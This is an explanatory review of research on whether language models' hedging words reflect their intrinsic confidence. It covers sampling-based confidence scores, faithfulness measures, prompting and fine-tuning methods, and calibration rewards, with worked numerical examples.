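Truth can influence the reward, contrary to DeVilling's claim. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards only correct ones. Even with an ordinary reward model, Llama's accuracy in mathematics rose by 19 percentage points in Leng and colleagues' experiment.

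Training seems to favour plain statements, with no marker of certainty or doubt, rather than expressions of confidence. In Zhou and colleagues' data, both the raters and the reward model favoured plain statements over boosters as well as over hedges. Readers may still take a plain statement as fairly confident, as people did when they rated sentences for confidence.

The politer medical answers in Puri and Prakash's data contained more hedges. So although the essay treats politeness as part of what makes models sound sure of themselves, it can also make an answer sound less certain than the model is.

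## Does a hedge show how sure the model is?

When a model writes that a bridge "may have opened in 1932", the hedge may depend on the model's intrinsic confidence, so that it would have stated the date plainly if its repeated answers had agreed. Or the hedge may be a courtesy that the model learned to use in certain situations, regardless of how sure it is.

If hedges reflect confidence, then within one subject, such as the opening dates of bridges, they should become more common as intrinsic confidence falls. At the same level of confidence, the user's mood and the seriousness of the question should make no difference. If hedges are courtesies, they should depend on the sensitivity of the subject, the user's tone and the place in the answer. For instance, a model might always soften its closing advice but never a date.

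With invented figures, the share of answers containing a hedge might look like this:

| Question | Repeated answers | If hedges report confidence | If hedges are courtesies |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the bridge open? | agree | 5% | 10% |
| When did the bridge open? | differ | 70% | 10% |
| How heavy a van can it carry? | agree | 5% | 60% |
| How heavy a van can it carry? | differ | 70% | 60% |

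Both explanations predict more hedging in the last row than in the first, so comparing only those two rows can't show which is right. Sensitive questions are often also difficult, so a useful test varies the model's confidence within one subject, or varies the subject and tone while keeping confidence the same.

### Why people hedge

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in linguistics and psychology on why people hedge. People hedge when they don't know something, but also to avoid embarrassing their listeners or imposing on them, as Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory describes. They hedge more when they talk to a manager or a teacher, and when the consequences are serious, as with a bad financial decision. They also hedge to protect themselves, since someone who was "sure" about a deadline looks worse if the date turns out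 to be wrong.

Listeners allow for tact when they interpret a hedge. In one experiment that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. They may have assumed that the speaker was breaking bad news gently. "Possible" is vague enough to allow such adjustments, since people use and understand it for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

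Models learned to write from people who had managers to placate and reputations to protect, and they can reproduce those people's polite hedges without sharing their motives. Readers used to human tact may then dismiss a hedge as politeness even when the model's answers do vary.

### Turning repeated answers into a score

To test the explanations, researchers need one number for the model's confidence and another for its wording. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* provides a method that later studies have adapted. The model first gives its most probable answer, which makes a claim $A$. It then answers the same question $k$ more times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A second language model, the judge, checks which of the new claims $A_i$ contradict the first:

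$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

The term in the sum is 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise. The study used 20 extra answers, but ten are enough for an example. Suppose a model's first answer is that a bridge opened in 1932, and the next ten are these:

| Sampled answer | Times | Contradicts 1932? |
|---|---|---|
| "1932" | 4 | no |
| "I think it opened in 1932" | 2 | no |
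| "The early 1930s" | 1 | no |
| "1931" | 2 | yes |
| "Probably 1928" | 1 | yes |

Three of the ten sampled answers contradict the first answer, so the confidence is 0.7. Hedges in the sampled answers don't affect the result, because the judge compares only the claims.

The judge rates the wording for decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give the claim after seeing only the answer. The study's judge roughly agreed with a survey in which people assigned probabilities to phrases such as "probably". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used the same survey to check their own judge. The median person put "probably" at 0.70, and their judge's average was 0.68. For "almost certain", the figures were 0.95 and 0.93.

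The faithfulness of an answer with $n$ claims is then one minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence:

$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |\text{dec}(A_j) - \text{conf}(A_j)|$$

For the bridge, where confidence is 0.7, different wordings would score as follows:

| Answer | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1932." | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| "It almost certainly opened in 1932." | 0.95 | 0.75 |
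| "It probably opened in 1932." | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| "There is a slight chance that it opened in 1932." | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The formula penalizes too much doubt in the same way as too little. The result depends on how much confidence a plain statement is taken to express. The table uses 1.0, but the five people who rated sentences for confidence in the survey described earlier gave one plain statement 78 out of 100. At 0.78, the plain answer would score 0.92, and most of its apparent fault would disappear.

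### The first results

The researchers applied this measure in 2024 to two GPT models and three Gemini models. The questions came from PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works, and from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' queries. A simple average would favour models that are confident about most questions and answer them plainly, so the researchers sorted answers into ten bands of confidence and weighted each band equally. A model that always answers plainly scores 0.5 on this adjusted measure.

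With an ordinary prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. None of them hedged, although even the most confident model averaged only about 0.8 confidence on PopQA. This is evidence against the reporting explanation, which predicts hedges wherever answers vary. The courtesy explanation fits better, since a question about a film's director calls for little tact. However, the prompt also asked for a succinct answer of at most one sentence, which may have discouraged any hedging.

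A later test of chatbots suggests that the habit wasn't confined to such prompts. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 experiment in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedge had accompanied a wrong answer, only about one wrong answer in nine would have been hedged.

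The 2024 study also told models to hedge precisely when they were uncertain. The best score rose to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA. That sounds like progress from 0.5, but a model could do as well without any link between its hedges and its confidence. If every answer has the same decisiveness $d$, and confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the adjusted score is

$$1 - \int_0^1 |d - v|\,dv = 0.5 + d - d^2$$

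A model that states every answer plainly ($d = 1$) scores 0.5, but one that always says "probably" ($d = 0.7$) scores 0.71. A score of 0.70 therefore can't show that a model hedges in the right places. The study's plots of decisiveness against confidence are more informative, and they show only a weak correlation. Models hedged some answers they gave consistently and stated others plainly even though their answers varied.

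### Could a model have its own vocabulary of doubt?

These tests score hedges by what they mean to people. A model might instead use "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.9 and "likely" whenever it is about 0.6. People would misread these hedges until they learned the pattern, but the hedges would still correspond to the model's confidence. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility on 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five sizes of Qwen3, with questions from 11 datasets on subjects including general knowledge, science, common sense and the detection of false statements.

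For each model and dataset, they collected the sentences containing a given marker and averaged the model's confidence in them. If $S$ sentences contain the marker $E$, its *marker internal confidence* is

$$\text{MIC}_E = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \text{ contains } E} \text{conf}(s)$$

They measured confidence by sampling 20 answers per question, much as in the 2024 study, and ignored markers that occurred fewer than ten times. They also counted the absence of a hedge as a marker.

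A model with a private code would have well-separated averages that stay the same from one task to another. For Qwen3 32B, some of the averages were:

| Marker | PopQA (obscure facts) | SimpleQA (hard facts) | HaluEval (spotting false statements) | MMLU (mixed subjects) | SciQ (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
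| "presumably" | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| "apparently" | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| "might" | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The model's confidence depends more on the task than on the hedge word. "Possibly" in a science answer went with higher confidence than "probably" in an answer about an obscure film. Within PopQA, average confidence differed by at most 0.16 across the six markers, while confidence for any single marker varied from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.18. So a reader who sees "might" instead of "likely" in one such answer learns almost nothing about the model's confidence.

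The other models had similar problems. Liu and Cohan divided the spread of a model's marker averages within a task by their mean and got values from 0.08 to 0.29. The models' confidence in individual sentences usually ranged from 0 to 1, so there was enough variation for the markers to reflect. Larger models used their markers more consistently from task to task but didn't separate them any better. Telling four of the models that they had excellent self-awareness moved their markers closer together.

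If a model picked its hedges at random, every marker in a task would have roughly the same average, equal to the model's average confidence on that task, and all the averages would rise together on easier tasks. The table is close to this pattern, but Qwen3 32B's choice between "probably" and "possibly" does carry some information about its confidence. "Probably" has the higher average in all 11 datasets, which would happen by luck about once in 2,000 tries. The words in the middle are less dependable. "Might", for example, ranks fifth of the six on PopQA and first on SimpleQA.

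### Why the order looked stable

At first, the order of the markers seemed to be the most consistent part of the results. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's markers by average confidence and compared the rankings between datasets, with 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Most models scored at least 0.68. But plain sentences were among the items ranked, and when the researchers left them out, agreement fell for 11 of the 13 models:

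| Model | Plain sentences included | Hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.32 | 0.12 |

For example, if "likely" ranks above "possibly" in one task and below it in another, the agreement between the two rankings is −1. If plain sentences rank first in both tasks, including them raises the agreement to 0.5, although the two hedges are no more consistent than before.

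The difference between hedging and not hedging was thus more stable than the differences among hedges. This partly supports the reporting explanation, since a model's confidence could affect whether it hedges even if the choice of hedge is mostly a matter of style. But plain sentences don't always go with the highest confidence. On the science questions, GPT-5's plain sentences averaged 0.74 and its sentences with "most likely" averaged 0.81. A plain sentence may include more detail for the sampled answers to contradict.

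The experiment can't show how often models hedge when nobody asks them to. Liu and Cohan describe their instruction as asking for a marker when the model is uncertain, but the printed prompt tells the model to convey its uncertainty by "precisely hedging your answer" and to provide "only your hedged answer". A model that follows this literally will hedge even answers it is sure of. Qwen3 32B wrote, "It is likely that the gas used in carbonated beverages is carbon dioxide", although its sampled answers agreed completely. It may have hedged only because the prompt told it to. Forced hedges would also raise the average confidence behind every marker on easy tasks, where the averages were highest and closest together.

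The method may also add to the bunching. The 2024 study removed the hedge from each claim before looking for contradictions, whereas Liu and Cohan gave the judge the whole sentence. "The bridge opened in 1932" contradicts an answer of 1931, but "the bridge possibly opened in 1932" arguably doesn't. If the judge reads the sentences this way, weak hedges will get higher confidence scores just because they rule out less.

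### A direction for expressed doubt

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for what controls hedging inside three aligned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They told the models to express uncertainty, had a larger model score the doubt in each answer, and picked out the questions that produced the most and the least doubt. They then subtracted each model's average internal state on the low-doubt questions from its average on the high-doubt ones, measuring both before the model had written anything. Anand and colleagues used the same method to find a direction for the assistant's style. Ji, Yu and colleagues call their direction the verbal uncertainty feature.

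Pushing a model's internal state along this direction made its answers express more doubt, and pushing it the opposite way made them express less. The direction therefore helps control the wording and isn't merely correlated with it. A direction found with one set of trivia questions had the same effect on two other sets.

Such a control could fit either explanation, since it might respond to the model's lack of knowledge or to the type of question. Ji and colleagues examined how closely expressed doubt follows actual uncertainty by comparing it with *semantic entropy*, another measure based on repeated answers. The method groups sampled answers that mean the same thing and calculates the Shannon index of these groups, which Gude and colleagues used to measure the diversity of constructions.

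The ten answers about the bridge form four groups, with six answers for 1932, two for 1931, and one each for 1928 and "the early 1930s". The entropy is 1.09. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all differed.

The researchers also included a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in this comparison. Before any adjustment, the correlations between expressed doubt and semantic entropy were:

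| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

All these correlations are positive, as the reporting explanation predicts. Differences in sensitivity are unlikely to have produced them, because the questions are all of one general kind. But most of the correlations are modest. With a correlation of 0.34, semantic entropy accounts for about 12% of the variation in expressed doubt, and a correlation of 0.60 corresponds to 36%.

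The low figures for PopQA are partly an artifact of the measure. A model that replies "I don't know" every time expresses great doubt, but its answers all mean the same, so their entropy is 0. The small Llama model declined 43% of the PopQA questions. Ji and colleagues consider this behaviour appropriate, although their measure counts it as a mismatch. Declining can't explain everything, however, because Mistral and the large Llama model declined similar shares of the questions (15% and 14%), yet their correlations were 0.15 and 0.59.

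Refusals also limit what the study can show about hedges. Ji and colleagues note that the models rarely expressed doubt about an answer they gave. Most of the expressed doubt therefore came from answers like "I don't know", not from words like "probably". A model could be fairly good at declining to answer when its answers vary and still choose its hedges badly.

### Changing the stakes but not the numbers

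The courtesy explanation needs a different test, one that changes the setting but keeps the facts the same. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of 100 estimated probabilities and asked them to summarize each list in words. The same numbers could stand for the risk of a catastrophic flood, a patient's cancer or a dangerous drug reaction, or for a bet, a restaurant recommendation or a sighting of the northern lights. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven others for how certain the estimate was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

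The researchers scored whether the phrases followed the same order as the numbers. A model lost points if it described a 65% risk as "likely" and a 75% risk as "unlikely". GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood, used the same phrase whenever it was given the same numbers, and was almost unaffected by the setting. It also used the phrases in line with the meanings experts have assigned them, with an average error of 0.08. At least one recent model can put a given probability into suitable words. If such a model hedges badly about its own answers, the reason is probably not a poor grasp of words like "likely".

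For most of the other models, the setting did affect the scores. But when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues grouped the settings by what was at stake, they found that the effect had no consistent direction. This is evidence against a simple version of the courtesy explanation, in which models become vaguer as the news gets worse.

This is weak evidence, though, because the score depends on order. A model could choose a phrase one step milder for every cancer risk than for the matching chance of northern lights and still score just as well, because the cancer risks would stay in the right order. Comparing the phrases themselves would test tact better. The models also had to reply with only the chosen phrases, so they could not add softer wording around them.

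The phrases for certainty look like better evidence of a trained habit. No model scored above 0.40, and all of them relied on a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", whatever the numbers were. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues connect this with a tendency towards noncommittal language. But the task itself may have led to such answers. Even in the least certain lists, about 95% of the estimates lay within 14 percentage points of the centre, and in the most certain ones within about 3 points. A person might reasonably call several of these lists "somewhat certain". The score also penalises the use of few phrases. In one version, a model using only two of the seven phrases, in perfect order, would get at most 0.36. When the researchers measured certainty by the variance of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

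In this experiment, the numbers came from outside the model, so it tests how models describe uncertainty they are given. They may describe their own uncertainty differently.

### The user's tone

The evidence on tone is mixed. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to put a probability into words when the scenario was more severe or the user's language was more anxious. This behaviour followed the situation, as the courtesy explanation predicts, although the models withheld an interpretation instead of hedging it. But in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of moral conflicts, adding a line about what other people thought of the dispute barely changed the balance of hedges and boosters.

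Ulmer and colleagues found that conversational context and domain strongly influenced how five commercial models expressed uncertainty. In some cases hedges and boosters matched the correctness of the answers perfectly, and in others the relation was reversed. The effect of domain fits the courtesy explanation, but a model may also know less about some domains than others. Without a measure of the model's confidence in each domain, the result fits both explanations.

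### When agreement is a poor guide

Most of these tests assume that a model is unsure when its repeated answers differ and sure when they agree. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) gives reason to doubt that agreement shows an aligned model is sure. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and grouped similar answers together. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group, whether they were right or wrong.

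If post-training causes this uniformity, base models should have less of it. Liu compared several models by the share of questions that produced only one group:

| Model | One group only |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 1.0% |
| Qwen3 14B, aligned | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, aligned | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B, aligned | 1.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B, aligned | 0.5% |

Liu measured the share at each stage of training in another model family. It was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after imitation and 4.0% after direct preference optimization. Preference training seems to have caused most of the change in that family, but Tülu 3 also had such training and hardly changed. A developer's training recipe evidently makes a large difference, and the figure for Qwen3 doesn't apply to aligned models in general.

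The size of the effect also depends on how the answers are grouped. Liu's main method compares pairs of neighbouring words, so it can put two answers with the same meaning in different groups. Base models tend to ramble, so some of their apparent variety may be only in wording. For the aligned model, a method that compares meanings put all the answers in a set into one group for 79% of sets, compared with 40% under Liu's main method.

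The sampling method gives maximum confidence to every question on which all ten answers agree, so among these questions it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. It scores 0.5 for discrimination, on a scale from 0.5 to 1.0. Liu found a little more information in the token probabilities within a single answer, since a model may reach the same date every time and still assign a fair probability to other tokens. A measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible tokens scored 0.60 on these questions, which is better than chance but too weak to replace sampling as the standard of comparison.

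Whether Qwen3 should hedge less after post-training depends on what intrinsic confidence means. If it is the tendency to give the same answer each time, then post-training has made the model more confident, and its hedges should become rarer to match. But if agreement between answers is only a sign of some underlying state, post-training can make that sign misleading. A hedge on an answer the model always repeats would then look like mere politeness, even though it was the only visible evidence of doubt.

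In one of Liu and Cohan's examples, Qwen3 32B wrote, "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", but its confidence by sampling was 1.00. By the usual measure, the hedge is badly unfaithful. However, all 20 sampled answers may have expressed the same doubt, so the score could reflect agreement about being uncertain. And if the birthplace is wrong, the hedge was a better guide to the answer's accuracy than the score.

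Sampling can also make a model look less sure than it is. Ji and colleagues found that repeated answers sometimes contain the same correct fact with different additional details, which raises the entropy. Overestimating and underestimating confidence both tend to weaken the measured link between hedges and confidence, so a low correlation can't by itself prove that hedges are merely polite. If agreement between answers overstated the confidence of the models that gave plain answers in 2024, those models had even more reason to hedge than the study could detect.

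### Where both explanations hold

A single answer can contain both hedges that reflect the model's confidence and hedges that are only polite. Suppose a model writes, "The bridge probably opened in 1932. You may want to ask the council before driving a van across." "Probably" could depend on how much the model's answers vary, while "may" could appear after every piece of advice. An average over both hedges would then show a weak link with confidence, because it would combine a strong link for "probably" with none for "may". The tests with short factual answers largely avoid this problem, but they leave out the longer, advisory answers in which polite hedges are most likely.

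They can also apply to different decisions about the same hedge. Liu and Cohan found that confidence was more consistently related to whether a hedge appeared than to which hedge was used. Habits of style or raters' preferences could determine whether the model writes "likely" or "presumably" after something else has led it to soften the sentence.

The balance may differ for models that reason before they answer. Liu and Cohan turned reasoning off where they could and used the lowest setting elsewhere, so their findings describe answers given with little or no reasoning. A long chain of reasoning lets a model produce and compare several candidate answers, which could bring the final wording closer to its real uncertainty. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva found with QwQ-32B that expressing more doubt during reasoning doesn't guarantee this.

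## Can models learn to hedge only when unsure, and do readers benefit?

Developers can try to match a model's hedges to its confidence by changing the prompt, rewriting finished answers or training the model further. Well-placed hedges help only if readers act on them sensibly, and most tests of these methods don't measure whether readers do.

### Changing the prompt

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) first added a short request to the prompts of 16 models, asking them to express uncertainty. This raised the adjusted faithfulness score by up to about 0.2, on a scale where a model that states everything without hedging gets 0.5. No single wording of the request worked best for every model.

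They then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer instructions, which describe the answering model as highly aware of how sure it is and give examples of hedged wording. A developer puts one of these instructions before the user's question, so the method needs no training and works on models whose weights are secret. On PopQA, the scores were:

| Model | Short request | Examples of hedges only | Full MetaFaith instruction |
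|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

The instructions in the middle column keep the examples but leave out the description of self-awareness. They produced about half the gain for Gemini and most of it for the other models, so much of the benefit came from showing the models how to hedge.

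Even the highest score could come from uniform hedging, which can reach 0.75 under the formula in the previous section (with $d = 0.5$). People preferred the MetaFaith answers to those written with the short request in 83% of comparisons, but they might also like hedges that barely reflect the model's confidence.

### Rewriting the finished answer

Another approach leaves the model alone and edits what it wrote. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, start with an estimate of confidence $\mu$, for example from the agreement among 20 sampled answers. They correct it using questions whose answers they know:

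$$\mu' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + b)}}$$

The numbers $w$ and $b$ are fitted so that the corrected confidence matches how often the model is right. With $w = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, for instance, a confidence of 90% would become about 65%. The system then looks up five phrases that convey roughly the corrected confidence and gives them to a language model, which edits the answer.

Yeh and colleagues fitted the correction on 30% of each of three datasets and tested it on the rest. When they estimated confidence from sampled answers, the calibration error of the wording fell by 45% to 59%. The method also did better than telling the model to hedge or giving the editor the corrected confidence without suggested phrases.

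Three small language models, not people, judged the edited answers. The same models had rated the phrases on the list, so the editor was choosing phrases they had already rated at the right level of confidence. Yeh and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human ones, but people could still interpret the edited answers differently.

The correction also aims at calibration, not faithful hedging, so it could add a hedge to a wrong date that the model always repeats.

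### Fine-tuning on hedged examples

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) presents Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains a model on answers whose hedges match its existing uncertainty, whether or not the answers are correct. For example, if a model gives 1932 as a bridge's opening date in seven of ten attempts, a training answer might read "It probably opened in 1932", even if the true year is 1930.

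Eikema and colleagues report large gains in faithfulness on several models and question sets, with no loss of accuracy, and say that the choice of hedges made little difference. They expect longer texts to be harder, because someone has to divide the text into claims and choose a hedge for each.

### Why a squared penalty favours honesty

Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers takes no account of how sure the model claims to be. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ from 0 to 1 along with its answer. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, the reward is then

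$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the penalty. For a model that is right with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model can't reduce the last term by changing its stated confidence. The term before it is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so stating that probability gives the lowest expected penalty. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

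Squaring the distance between $q$ and $a$ removes an incentive to exaggerate. If the penalty were the distance itself, a model that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%.

Some other penalties also favour honest confidence figures but can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. A logarithmic penalty is $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. A model with an even chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19 points, if it stated 50%, but it could get 0 points by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With the squared penalty, an honest model averages $p^2$ points, or 0.25 in this case, so it does better by trying to answer correctly.

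### Rewarding a model for judging itself

A reward based on correctness improves calibration, but it doesn't measure whether the model's stated confidence matches its intrinsic confidence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) reward that match directly. Their model answers each question several times and attaches a confidence score to every sentence. Most of the reward is conventional. An answer earns points if its scores match the agreement among the sampled answers, and also for correctness, calibration and format.

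The new part is that the model also predicts what share of its confidence scores are faithful. If $F_{\text{pred}}$ is this prediction and $F_{\text{gold}}$ is the measured share, the quality of its self-assessment is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

When an answer is more faithful than the average for its group, training multiplies that advantage by $1 + Z$. Suppose three of an answer's four scores are faithful, a measured share of 0.75. A prediction of 0.75 doubles the advantage, while a prediction of 0.25 multiplies it by 1.75. Accurate self-assessment therefore adds a modest bonus to answers that were already faithful.

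Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested them on ten datasets. They also tested MetaFaith, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning and the same reinforcement learning without the self-assessment bonus:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Qwen3 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
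| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without the bonus | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with the bonus | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 63%" over standard reinforcement learning is for Qwen. For Llama, the bonus improved faithfulness by about 9%. Without the bonus, Qwen did fairly well on PopQA (0.75) but scored only 0.20 on HaluEval, a test of spotting false statements. With the bonus, it scored 0.82 on HaluEval.

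The gain over the original Llama model is less certain than the differences between the training methods. Llama's starting scores on all ten datasets exactly match its best-prompt scores in the MetaFaith paper, even though the 2026 study uses a revised faithfulness measure. One set of numbers may therefore come from a different measure than the rest.

Still, the trained models scored well above 0.75, which a model can get on the older measure by hedging uniformly. Liu and colleagues also found that the method worked about equally well at every level of intrinsic confidence, while the original models and those trained on hedged examples did poorly when confidence was low. This consistency is better evidence than an average score that the models had learned when to express doubt.

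Accuracy depended heavily on the training questions. For the main results, Liu and colleagues chose questions on which the model had rated its own hedging as especially good or especially bad. When they chose questions at random instead, Qwen's faithfulness was still 0.76 but its accuracy fell to 23%, even though the reward included correctness. Qwen's accuracy also fell after Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, from 55% to 38%, while Llama's didn't change. Eikema and colleagues' finding that this tuning preserves accuracy may therefore not hold for every model.

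Greater faithfulness can also come with worse calibration. For Llama, the average squared gap between intrinsic confidence and correctness was larger with the bonus (0.26) than without it (0.20). For Qwen, the bonus reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.19.

### What is lost between the number and the words

The trained models express confidence as numbers, so a second model rewrites their answers with suitable hedges. With the rewriting, the average faithfulness score fell from 0.84 to 0.82 for Llama and stayed at 0.83 for Qwen. People preferred the rewritten answers to those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in 95% to 98% of comparisons on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. Because the rewriting is a separate step, a developer can adapt the wording to a different audience without retraining the model.

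These scores understate what is lost when words replace numbers, because they are calculated as if each hedge had one meaning. A reader can tell that 68% is higher than 62%, but a model may express both as "probably". Readers also disagree about what "probably" means, whereas a number makes the intended probability clear.

Yeh and colleagues try to account for this by describing each phrase with a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities that readers might assign to it. The curve's two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, determine both the average reading, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and how closely readers agree, $\alpha+\beta$. Their measure of a phrase's quality asks how much the curve would change once the reader learned whether the answer was right:

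$$\text{FD} = (\alpha + \beta) \times \text{KL}(\text{curve after} \parallel \text{curve before})$$

KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A lower FD is better, since it means less surprise. Take two phrases that readers place at 80% on average, one of which they mostly agree about and one of which they don't:

| Phrase | $\alpha + \beta$ | FD if the answer is right | FD if the answer is wrong |
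|---|---|---|---|
| Readers mostly agree | 10 | 0.12 | 1.80 |
| Readers disagree widely | 1 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

In both cases, the more ambiguous phrase gets the better score, although it is less informative. Yeh and colleagues' system limits this problem by keeping the level of agreement fixed when it corrects the confidence and by looking for phrases with a similar curve. But a developer who trained a model to minimize FD could end up rewarding vagueness.

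### Side effects of changing the style

Training for a plainer or shorter style can also affect how a model handles uncertainty. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, fine-tuned the Qwen3.8 27B assistant on 519 short Korean answers without lists or headings. In the first of three training runs, the share of answers with bullet points fell from 97.3% to 0.6%, and the median length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152.

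Han then tested the models on questions about social groups that can't be answered from the information given, so the right response is "unknown". The three restyled models wrongly chose a person or group 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more often than the original model, but only the largest increase was clearly distinguishable from chance. Models trained on the long, unedited answers to the same prompts made this error 1.4 to 1.6 points less often than the original. The two sets of models differed by 2.3 points on average, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

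The short answers also contained fewer hedges and clarifying questions, so either brevity or reduced hedging could explain the result. Han tried to separate these explanations by training three more models on short answers that kept the hedges. The models' rates of choosing a person or group changed by −0.6, +1.7 and −2.5 points, which is too inconsistent to show whether keeping hedges helps.

Disclaimers changed much more. Han asked the models for investment advice, which Korean industry rules require to carry warnings, such as that the investor could lose money. By a strict count, the original model gave 27.6% of the required warnings and the restyled one 6.1%. When Han limited both models to about 200 characters, the difference was too small to detect. At 400 or 800 characters it was 3 to 5 percentage points, so the restyled model's shorter answers could account for most of the drop. These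 figures are less certain than the others because Han couldn't confirm afterwards which model had produced each set of investment answers.

Short answers can still include warnings. After further training on examples that included them, one model gave 94.5% of the required warnings, while its ordinary answers had a median length of 204 characters. Developers who train for brevity may therefore need to train separately for the warnings they want to keep.

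The measurements were sensitive to style, and text patterns designed for one style of writing may miss warnings in another. Han counted warnings with a strict and a looser set of patterns. The strict set matched 99% of the warnings that the looser set found in answers from the model trained to give warnings, but only 44% of those it found in the restyled model's answers.

### New subjects and new languages

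The best training method carried over well to other subjects. Liu and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models learned from questions about obscure facts but scored at least 0.81 on every other dataset, including mathematics. When trained on mathematical word problems instead, the models averaged 0.80 and 0.81 across the ten datasets.

Yeh and colleagues' correction also worked on a dataset other than the one it was fitted on. The version fitted on TruthfulQA reduced calibration error on MMLU, a mixed set of exam questions, by 62.3%, compared with 49.8% for the version fitted on MMLU itself. Yeh and colleagues suggest that a dataset where the model is only slightly miscalibrated gives a weak signal to learn from.

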